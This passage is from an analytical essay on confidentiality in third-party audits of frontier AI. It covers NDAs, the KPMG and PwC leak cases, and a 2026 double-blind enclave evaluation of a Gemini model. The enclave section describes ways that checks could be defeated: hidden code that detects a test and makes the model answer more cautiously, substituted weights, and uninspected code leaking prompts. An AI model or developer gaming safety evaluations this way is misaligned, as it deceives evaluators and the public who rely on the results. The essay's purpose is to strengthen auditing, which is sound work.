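The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies with models near the frontier, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The paper, written in January 2026, suggests that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

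At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says, and at AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A stricter NDA would not fix that weakness, because an NDA protects the company from the auditor. Technology could help at AAL-4, where auditors would use attestation and cryptographic logs to check that no hidden models existed. But AAL-4 also involves interviews, inspections at short notice, and rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared computing power. Even in the most technical audit the paper describes, people would see a great deal of confidential information, and the company would want them to keep it secret.

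### Reading secrets on site

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive NDA. The company could also give auditors monitored devices. The idea comes partly from mergers, where a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data but stays out of business decisions that the data could influence. Auditors who broke the rules could face professional sanctions as well as a claim for damages.

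Controlled premises and devices make it hard to take copies away, and the NDA covers what people remember. The drawback is that the rest of the audit team has to rely on colleagues' accounts of documents it has not read.

Monitoring the devices could also expose the auditors' methods, because a company that does so can see which files the auditors open and what they search for. The paper also says that companies should not be able to observe the auditors' tests, which is hard to reconcile with monitored devices unless someone other than the company does the monitoring. This matters a lot for private tests, but it may not matter much for interviews and documents, because the company will learn what the auditors asked about anyway.

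*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes such controls in more detail. The report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. It lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven risks. The table gives examples of each.

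| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports | Session logs; security screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Review of query patterns | Ban on logging data to build a copy |
| Bypassing of safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on access | Rules for disclosing weaknesses responsibly |
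| Use of the model to cause harm | Access that depends on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that prevent data loss | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen login details | Multifactor authentication | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access begins |
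| Access that outlasts the audit | Automatic expiry of credentials | Checks when an audit ends | Expiry clauses |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for every contractual one. They do not treat technology as sufficient for any of the seven risks. Even for model theft, where they recommend enclaves, they also want a contract that protects intellectual property and requires evaluators to destroy data. These recommendations are expert opinion about sensible practice. Hurel and colleagues did not test whether the controls work, and they describe their risk ratings as indicative.

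Google supported the project, although the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google has an interest in the result because such evaluators test its models. The table has no row for a developer that reads an evaluator's private tests or trains on them. This is partly because the report is about the security risk of giving evaluators access, and Google need not have influenced the omission. But an evaluator that used the table as a contract checklist would protect the developer thoroughly and leave its own secrets unprotected.

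One of the contractual controls is a non-compete clause, like the one Wilson signed. A university professor gives up little by promising not to work for a competitor. The same promise could seriously restrict specialists in AI evaluation, because there are few of them and their skills are mostly useful to companies that compete with one another. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally does not allow contracts to stop individuals from taking another job.

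### Whether NDAs silence auditors

Critics of NDAs can point to OpenAI's right of approval, which would let the company suppress a bad result. The public might not even learn that a test took place.

The pymetrics contract shows that this is a choice, because it protected the company's code and data but also gave the auditors an explicit right to publish unfavourable findings. In some ways auditors are safer with such a contract than without one, since the company has already agreed to publication and would find it harder to sue. METR's terms for its 2026 report show that large AI companies will sometimes accept something similar.

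These examples may not be typical. A company is more likely to promise publication when it expects to do well, and the pymetrics audit was favourable. As long as audits are voluntary, a company that fears the result can refuse the audit or insist on a right to approve what is published. Auditors also know that the company decides whether to work with them again. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may lead them to soften their conclusions, and a right to publish does not remove that pressure.

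A right to publish also does little if the company can redact whatever it likes. The pymetrics auditors avoided this problem because their contract listed what was confidential and gave them the final decision on the text. Where the secrets are too varied to list, someone has to decide case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the company's board receive the full report, the public receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions. It also points to AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations that calls for evaluators to disclose any limits on their access and on what they may publish. Readers would then at least know when a company had the power to remove something.

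NDAs do not have to silence auditors, but auditors often lack the bargaining power to get good terms. Legislation could give them more. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit and publish a summary of the results. Gerchick (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The law applies only to some tools and to jobs connected with the city, so that figure does not measure noncompliance, but it suggests that a narrow duty to publish will not produce many public audits. Some of the auditors who did this work have also argued that these audits do not fully evaluate the tools.

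### What an NDA cannot forbid

Some disclosures are lawful whatever the contract says. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, forbids developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers. It also forbids retaliation against them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns.

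The protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition does not mention contractors or outside auditors. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to reports to an outside auditor. Because an employee who reveals a secret to an auditor in an interview cannot rely on SB 53, an audit contract should state that staff may answer the auditor's questions freely.

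Federal law covers more people. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual, including someone who works for an auditor, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The act protects them from liability under trade-secret law but does not expressly mention breach-of-contract claims. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also prohibits anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to it. That could matter if an AI company had misled its investors about safety.

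None of these rules gives an auditor a general right to go to the press. The federal rules apply only to suspected violations of the law, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal, such as releasing a model after hurried testing. An auditor who finds a legal but worrying practice can tell the public only if the contract allows it.

These protections also help only people who have something to report. An auditor who has read a company's records can report a crime even if the NDA forbids it. That auditor might never have learned of the crime if an enclave had released only an agreed score.

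## KPMG and PwC Australia: what happened when audit and advisory firms broke confidentiality

AI auditing is too new to have many recorded cases of people being penalised for breaking NDAs. Accounting and tax advice, by contrast, have licences, regulators and a long history in the courts. Two large firms, KPMG in the United States and PwC in Australia, misused confidential information, and public records describe both cases in detail.

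### How KPMG got the test in advance

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks US accounting firms by inspecting a sample of their audits. It chooses the sample in secret, because a firm that knew which audits would be inspected could improve those and neglect the rest. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before.

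*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order whose facts the firm admitted, describes KPMG's response. KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it had used to choose them. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner who oversaw audit quality, told him in his first week to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet's boss, Thomas Whittle, soon had the whole list and forwarded it to Middendorf with the comment "We will not be broadcasting this."

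KPMG had already locked most of the 2015 audit files, so the list was mainly useful for preparing answers to inspectors' questions. The 2016 list arrived while KPMG could still revise the files. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them, but auditing standards allowed 45 days to put the files in order. Sweet, Holder and others used that time to review the files of seven banks on the list and suggest revisions. David Britt, another partner, told colleagues that the reviews were routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

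PCAOB inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' reserves for bad loans. In 2016 they made no comments on the general part of those reserves, and they cited two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as examples of good quality. Whittle worried that if KPMG stopped receiving the lists and its results worsened again, the change would be hard to explain. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

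KPMG had obtained the test in advance, as an AI developer might obtain a private benchmark. The replacement banks worked like held-out problems, and the difference was much clearer than in OpenAI's FrontierMath scores. Ten banks are a small sample, and some may have been harder to audit than the original ones. But KPMG had revised the files on the list to get through the inspection, so the leak probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI received the FrontierMath problems under a contract, but there is no evidence that it misused them.

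### How the leak came to light

In February 2017 Wada gave Holder 47 ticker symbols, which she took to be the full list for that year. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed much more than in 2016. Whittle told Sweet to warn certain partners discreetly, but one partner suspected from the warning that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

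The SEC's order mentions no earlier alarm at the PCAOB, although the leaks had gone on for nearly two years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), which contains allegations, not findings, suggests that the PCAOB missed the simple precaution of removing inspectors' access to a firm's list when they were reassigned. Wada could still open the KPMG list after he had moved to inspecting another firm. The database warned users that misuse could bring civil or criminal penalties, but it did not block his access.

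A secure enclave would not have stopped these leaks, because Sweet and Wada worked for the regulator that chose which audits to inspect. Ordinary access controls would have helped more. An AI evaluator faces the same risk whenever one of its staff takes a job with a developer.

| Date | KPMG case |
|---|---|
| April–May 2015 | Sweet takes PCAOB files to KPMG |
| March 2016 | Wada leaks 13 names, and KPMG revises files |
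| February 2017 | Wada leaks 47 names, and a KPMG partner becomes suspicious |
| January 2018 | Prosecutors unseal criminal charges, and the SEC opens its own case |
| March 2019 | A jury convicts Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud |
| June 2019 | The SEC fines KPMG $50 million |
| December 2023 | An appeals court sends the criminal case back for dismissal |
| January–March 2024 | A judge vacates the guilty pleas of Britt and Holder |

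### The fine and the failed convictions

The SEC fined KPMG $50 million both for the leak and because its auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. Some auditors had also lowered the pass mark and passed with less than 25% of the answers right. The order censured the firm, made its auditors take ethics training and required it to hire an independent consultant.

KPMG now locks electronic audit files within two business days of issuing a report, one change that does not rely on anyone's honesty. Once the files are locked, a leaked list would be much less useful.

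The authorities had less success with the criminal cases. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they appealed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In December 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in another case that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In a July 2023 filing with that court, *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that they had not shown the inspection lists to be property either, because the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The jury had already acquitted both men of conspiring to defraud the SEC, so no conviction was left.

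Britt, Whittle, Sweet and Holder had pleaded guilty, and their convictions were also thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison.

KPMG was still fined for the leak under a professional rule requiring integrity, which applied whether or not the lists were property. But whether such information counts as property could matter to a government body that tests AI models, since its private questions, like the lists, may have value only for public oversight. A commercial evaluator that sells its tests would have a better argument that they are property.

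The SEC's separate cases against Middendorf and Wada failed because of its own access controls. Administrative staff in its enforcement division had opened internal memoranda meant for the people who advise the commission on its rulings. A review found no evidence that this had harmed anyone, but the SEC dropped dozens of cases, including these (*In re Pending Administrative Proceedings*, 2023).

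Other professional penalties did take effect. In 2021 the SEC barred Britt and Whittle indefinitely from practising as accountants before it, as Compliance Week reported. The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. It was the largest fine the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

### PwC and the Australian Treasury's tax plans

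On 11 December 2013, Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The Treasury was planning laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding Australian tax and wanted expert advice. Collins signed two more agreements, in April 2016 and February 2018.

He passed on what he learned to colleagues in Australia and abroad, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023). PwC used the information to win clients by helping them get around a law that took effect in January 2016. The first round of this work earned the firm at least A$2.5 million and put A$180 million a year in tax at risk. PwC later identified 63 partners and staff, some of whom had since left, who had received at least one email containing the information. It pointed out that the emails themselves did not show that anyone was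 breaching a confidence.

Hardware could not have hidden the plans from Collins, because the Treasury wanted his opinion of them. Nor can an AI company use hardware to hide what an auditor learns by interviewing its staff or reading its decision records.

By April 2016, the tax office had noticed that companies were working to avoid the new law. Later that year, it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC withheld many of them, claiming legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. In a 2022 case over about 15,500 documents, a judge found that PwC had wrongly claimed privilege for more than half.

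By the end of 2017 the tax office had found hints of the breach in PwC's emails. In 2018 it asked the Treasury for a copy of its confidentiality agreement with Collins, but the law protecting taxpayers' secrets kept it from explaining exactly why, and it could express only "general concerns". This made the agreement harder to enforce.

| Date | PwC Australia case |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Collins signs his first agreement |
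| By April 2015 | The breaches are under way |
| Late 2017 | The tax office finds hints of them |
| March 2018 | It gives documents to the police, but about a year later they and the tax office conclude there is too little evidence |
| July 2020 | It refers Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax agents |
| December 2022 | The board publishes its sanctions on Collins and PwC |
| January 2023 | The press reports them |
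| May 2023 | A Senate committee publishes PwC's emails, the chief executive steps down and the Treasury calls in the police |
| September 2025 | The board deregisters the former chief executive |

The first press reports came nearly eight years after the April 2015 date. The board's first sanctions were modest. It deregistered Collins and barred him from reapplying for two years, and told PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest, improve its internal controls and report on its progress twice a year.

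The consequences became much more serious after the emails came out. International Tax Review's *PwC to sell part of Australian firm amid tax leaks scandal* reported that PwC had agreed to sell its government consulting business for A$1. According to the Australian Department of Finance's February 2026 briefing, *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia*, the firm agreed not to bid for federal work until July 2025 and, as part of the sale, promised to stay out of most government consulting until November 2028. The briefing also reports that the former chief executive, Tom Seymour, lost his registration for four years, twice as long as Collins, and that three other partners received written cautions.

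At the time of that briefing, the police investigation was still open and PwC still held an audit contract worth about A$11.5 million, which had begun in February 2024. The government had relied on PwC's agreement not to bid. A bill introduced in September 2025 would require a formal process for excluding unethical suppliers.

### Contractual, professional and criminal duties

| Duty | KPMG | PwC Australia |
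|---|---|---|
| Signed promises | PCAOB staff certified that they would keep its information secret, even after they left | Collins signed three agreements with the Treasury |
| Professional rules | Accountants and their firms must act with integrity | Tax agents must act with integrity and manage conflicts of interest |
| Criminal law | Wire fraud convictions, later thrown out | Police investigation still open in February 2026 |

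Most of the lasting penalties came from professional rules, which also covered people who had made no promise to the PCAOB. Middendorf had never worked there, and the SEC's order against KPMG did not rely on a confidentiality agreement between the firm and the PCAOB. AI developers have no comparable licence to lose. If a developer got test questions from an evaluator's former employee, the evaluator would probably have to rely on trade-secret law or a clause in its contract with the developer.

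The contracts in the PwC case were useful mainly as evidence. The Tax Practitioners Board cited them to show that Collins had been told in writing not to share the information. The Department of Finance's list of consequences includes no damages for breach of contract.

No penalty could undo the disclosure to PwC's clients. The PCAOB could at least repeat its 2016 inspections using KPMG's audits of other banks, but an AI evaluator with only one private test would have to write a new one if it leaked. The repeat inspections did not compensate investors who had received KPMG's audit reports, and the court could clear Holder's record but could not undo the eight months she had served.

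### What penalties can do that technology cannot

Legal enforcement could still hold individuals accountable. Investigators could identify who had made each phone call and forwarded each list, and regulators sanctioned senior people such as Marcello and Seymour. An anonymous attacker who breaks into an enclave through its hardware may not have a licence that regulators could revoke.

Professional duties also give colleagues a reason to speak up. The KPMG partner who became suspicious had no technical means to detect a leak, but she knew that the firm should not have that information. KPMG then reported itself, and the SEC took its cooperation into account when it accepted the settlement.

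These deterrents did not prevent either breach. The people involved knew the information was sensitive, worked in licensed professions and had much to lose. More recently, staff at KPMG's Australian firm passed confidential information about the telecom company Optus to colleagues who were bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *KPMG Australia faces probe by corporate regulator* (2026) reported that Australia's corporate regulator began investigating three partners after a whistleblower alleged that the firm had misused client data to win audits. The bank ANZ has since dropped KPMG after 57 years, according to Colliander's *KPMG:s globala chefsjurist lämnar* (2026).

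Scandals are a poor measure of deterrence because nobody can count the accountants who considered leaking and decided against it. They are better evidence about detection. A suspicious colleague exposed the KPMG leak, and a tax office with legal power to demand documents uncovered PwC's. A private AI evaluator has no such power over a developer, so it depends much more on someone inside speaking up.

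Delay would also matter more in AI. The KPMG leaks went undetected for longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A fine several years later might still hurt a developer that had cheated on a safety test, but by then people would have relied on the false result for most of the time the model was in use.

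## The 2026 double-blind test of a Google Gemini model

People at KPMG and PwC could misuse confidential information because they could read it. A secure enclave should let an AI model answer an evaluator's questions without anyone at the developer reading them. In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial models this way. OpenMined, which supplied the software, had tested an early version on non-secret material two years earlier.

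### The 2024 trial

OpenMined's partners in 2024 were staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They treated the model and the test as confidential, but both were already public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own. Five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

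Each organisation set up a server that held its real asset and a mock version, which had the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write and try out the evaluation code on the mocks. The researcher then submitted the code with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations read the code and rules, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the test. Their servers then sent the real model and data over encrypted connections to the enclave, which ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

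Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest deciding what to run and approving it.

That proportion could change a lot in a real audit. Reviewers approve a program, not each question, so a test with thousands of questions need not take them longer than a test with five. But reviewing the code of a commercial model could take much longer than reviewing GPT-2's, which is public and fairly simple. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation spent getting internal permission to take part. Trask and colleagues wanted to assess this too, but gave no figure for it.

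The trial also exposed the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them, because both sides had to read all the code before approving it. A developer would normally want to hide this, but Anthropic lost nothing because GPT-2's architecture is public. For a commercial model, OpenMined needed a way to let each side approve code that it could not fully read.

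### How a remote user checks an enclave

Google's partners in the 2026 test were OpenMined, two evaluators and MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit whose staff include Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In their paper on the test, Trask and colleagues describe a chain of checks that begins when the manufacturer makes the chip.

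The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor uses them to derive a private key, which signs its reports, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming that the public keys belong to its processors. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to sign the certificates, a fake enclave could produce reports that looked genuine.

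A different key protects the data. The processor creates this key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The cloud company that owns the machine should therefore see only encrypted data in memory or on disk, although researchers showed in 2025 that physical attacks can get around such protection.

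Encryption does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. For example, if the enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed its report. The enclave therefore needs an operating system modified to remove remote login and support for a keyboard, mouse or screen, and programs with little or no ability to send messages out.

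**Measurement.** A remote user needs to know that the enclave is running this restricted software. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing control to it. The layers range from the firmware through the core of the operating system to the application. The chip puts all the fingerprints in its signed report.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Users use this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. Without the key in the report, an attacker could show a user a valid report from a genuine enclave while collecting the user's data on another machine.

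**Reproducible builds.** A fingerprint is a long number, and a user has to know which software it belongs to. The developers can solve this by publishing the source code and a build process that always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the file, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. Most users can leave this to others, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution.

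Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since users already trust the manufacturer to vouch for the signatures. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud company could not plant a special version to spy on one evaluator.

Before sending any data, each user checks the signature, the certificates and every fingerprint. The user also sends the enclave a random number, which the new report must include. This stops an attacker from reusing a report from before someone tampered with the machine.

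### Letting each side hide its code

These checks protect a customer from a cloud company, but in a double-blind evaluation the enclave also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, a cryptography puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could write a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Each would check that the enclave was running exactly that program before sending in a number.

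This works because both sides can read the whole program. In an AI evaluation, the developer's code may reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal the evaluator's methods. If either side hides its code, the other has to approve code it can't read, which might copy its secrets out of the enclave.

OpenMined uses an allow-list, which names the only operations that hidden code may use. Even a very secret model is built from simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are public in open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The secret is how the developer combines them. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts call only operations on the list. The list includes calculations but nothing that sends data over a network or writes it where it could leak. The evaluator can hide parts of its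 own code in the same way.

The allow-list shows an evaluator where its questions can go, but it gives much less assurance that the answers are honest. Hidden code could use only permitted calculations to detect a test and make the model answer more cautiously, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. An allow-list also cannot stop secrets from leaking through the result, because that is supposed to leave the enclave.

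### The test in seven steps

Trask and colleagues describe the full procedure as follows:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
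4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions for practice. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its code, with parts blacked out if necessary, and its private assets over an encrypted connection. The enclave does not run the code yet.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with the allow-list check on the hidden parts, and sends its approval.
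7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

A developer could stop a test by switching off the enclave, but this would not show it the answers, and the evaluator would notice. Repeated interruptions would look suspicious, though an evaluator might find it hard to prove that they were deliberate.

### What the evaluators ran

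AVERI went first, followed by the Singapore institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. PySyft, OpenMined's software, handled the submission, approval and execution of code in both the 2024 and 2026 trials.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
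| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processor protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| Graphics chip | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Code the evaluator could inspect | All of it, including the architecture | Only part of Google's |

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a family of benchmarks that test whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. MLCommons lists 12 hazard categories and more than 24,000 prompts per language for the main safety test, with half the prompts public for practice and half private. The prompts for the Gemini test came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts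 to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The reserve prompts made this a more serious trial than the one in 2024. If they had leaked, MLCommons would have lost questions that no developer had seen. Google also put a real commercial secret into the enclave, though not its most valuable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model from 2025, and Google had much stronger ones by August 2026. OpenMined and Google both call it "frontier class", which overstates its capabilities.

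Google has a commercial interest in showing that the method works, because it sells confidential computing to its cloud customers (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). Half of the 30 people who wrote the paper on the test list Google as an employer or affiliation. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. However, the paper does openly describe what the pilot left undone, and most of the criticisms below draw on it.

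### How much of the test depended on Google

Enclaves are meant to keep a cloud company from spying on its customers. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking this protection would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude, which they consider unlikely. But in this test Google was both the cloud company and the developer that was not supposed to see the questions. The chip manufacturers, Intel and NVIDIA, were independent of Google.

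Google also verified the attestation. The design has each party check the chip's report itself, without a central service, but in the pilot the parties relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which was a party to the evaluation, did the verification.

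Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system, which is part of a Google product called Confidential Space. The source code is open, and an outside party has validated the process that turns it into a finished system. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot produce an identical file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a system whose fingerprint Google had published, but it had to trust Google and the outside validator that this system matched the public source code.

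The most serious gap was probably in the code that ran Gemini. The allow-list works only if that code consists of operations from open-source libraries, but Google's code also used proprietary ones. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering for a pilot. As a result, AVERI could not inspect some of the code, and the allow-list could not cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but the paper does not mention whether the Singapore institute was told.

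The uninspected code handled the evaluators' questions in readable form, because a model cannot answer them otherwise. It exchanged data with the other programs through Unix domain sockets, which connect only programs on the same machine. That is a sensible precaution, but the code could still have opened a different kind of connection unless something blocked it. The enclave's operating system may have blocked such connections, though the paper does not explain how tightly it confined Google's code. Commercial software often records errors or reports usage to its maker, and one reason to inspect code is to find routines that do this. There is no evidence that any of the questions leaked.

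*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement of the test, states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More accurately, Google could have seen them only if code that no outsider had checked was faulty or if someone had deliberately deceived the evaluators.

The Gemini test still protected the questions much better than zero data retention would, under which they reach the developer's ordinary servers in readable form. In the test, they were readable only inside a temporary, encrypted machine, which rules out most accidental leaks.

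The pilot offered weaker protection against deliberate misuse by Google, which wrote the uninspected code, built the operating system and ran the verification service. Misusing these components would probably have required several employees to cooperate, and they could have left evidence. A contract could help deter employees from doing this, and would give AVERI a claim against Google if a deception were discovered.

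Google relied on AVERI much less than AVERI relied on Google. The weights stayed on Google's own cloud, and Google could read the open-source software that controlled access to them. The enclave therefore protected both sides, but unequally. In the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI's signed NDA and its unverifiable promise about data retention had also protected the two sides unequally.

### Using another company's cloud

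An evaluator could ask for a different company to host the enclave and a different one to verify it. The 2024 trial showed this can be done, at least with a small public model. The software would allow it too, since either party can start the enclave. Trask and colleagues also noted in 2024 that anyone could run an attestation service, provided its users trusted the operator.

A developer may reasonably object to sending its weights to a competitor's data centre. Google, for example, would have to trust the same kind of hardware protection that it asked AVERI to trust, with a much more valuable secret at stake. But if a developer will not put its weights in an enclave on someone else's machines, evaluators have some reason to hesitate before putting their questions in an enclave on the developer's machines.

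Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a service that tests medical AI models on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code. When a hospital supplies the data and another company supplies the model, Google provides only the machine and has no obvious interest in the result. The usual argument about collusion therefore applies much better here than it did to Gemini.

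A neutral cloud would not solve the problem of the uninspected code. Google would have to rewrite that code using open components or let someone both sides trusted read it. That person would learn Google's secrets and would presumably have to sign an NDA.

### Whether it was the public model

The paper does not describe any check that the weights Google uploaded were the ones used in its public service. Google had no obvious reason to substitute a different model in a pilot, but a company facing a test with legal consequences might have one.

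The model in the enclave may also differ from the commercial product for innocent reasons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* states that the company trained the model on its own Tensor Processing Units, while the enclave used an NVIDIA chip. Moving a model between types of hardware can change its calculations slightly. A commercial product may also have filters or instructions around the model that the enclave lacked, which can affect how it responds to a dangerous request.

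The evaluators could check for large differences between the enclave and the public service without revealing anything confidential. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language, and an evaluator could send some of them to both. If the model refused far more requests in the enclave, the evaluator would know that something was wrong. This check would not catch code that specifically recognised the private prompts, although such code would be difficult to write without access to them.

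Google could solve this more thoroughly by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and having the enclave compare the uploaded file with it. Google would also have to show that its public service was using the same weights, perhaps by running the service in an enclave too. That would change Google's business much more than a one-off test.

### Who read the answers

Trask and colleagues include a diagram in which the enclave sends the evaluator only "aggregate metrics", such as the percentage of unsafe answers. In the experiment they describe, however, AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff judged the outputs. The staff therefore saw individual answers, or at least enough of each one to decide whether it broke the rules.

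AILuminate normally uses a tuned group of AI models to grade answers. The partners could in principle have loaded those models into the enclave and released only the final percentage. AVERI would then have learned less about Gemini, which would have protected Google better. But automated graders make mistakes. Using human graders brought the test closer to what a safety auditor needs, but provided less privacy than the setup in the diagram.

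Once AVERI had decrypted the answers, the enclave no longer protected them. Some may have contained hazardous information, since the prompts asked about weapons and cyberattacks. To stop AVERI from publishing the answers or using them to train another model, Google would have needed a contract. The paper does not describe the terms between Google and AVERI.

According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the responses. That protects the test, but it would make a disagreement hard to resolve. If AVERI had found that 5% of Gemini's answers were unsafe, Google could not have read those answers to check whether AVERI had graded them fairly, and its engineers would not have known what to fix. The pymetrics auditors, by contrast, gave the company 30 days to correct problems before they published.

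AVERI could reveal a few prompts to explain a bad result, and then retire them from the benchmark. Alternatively, an independent expert could regrade a sample under an NDA. Both are ordinary agreements about who may read what. The parties would be better off making them before the test, since a company that has just received a bad score has less reason to agree to fair terms.

### The missing scores

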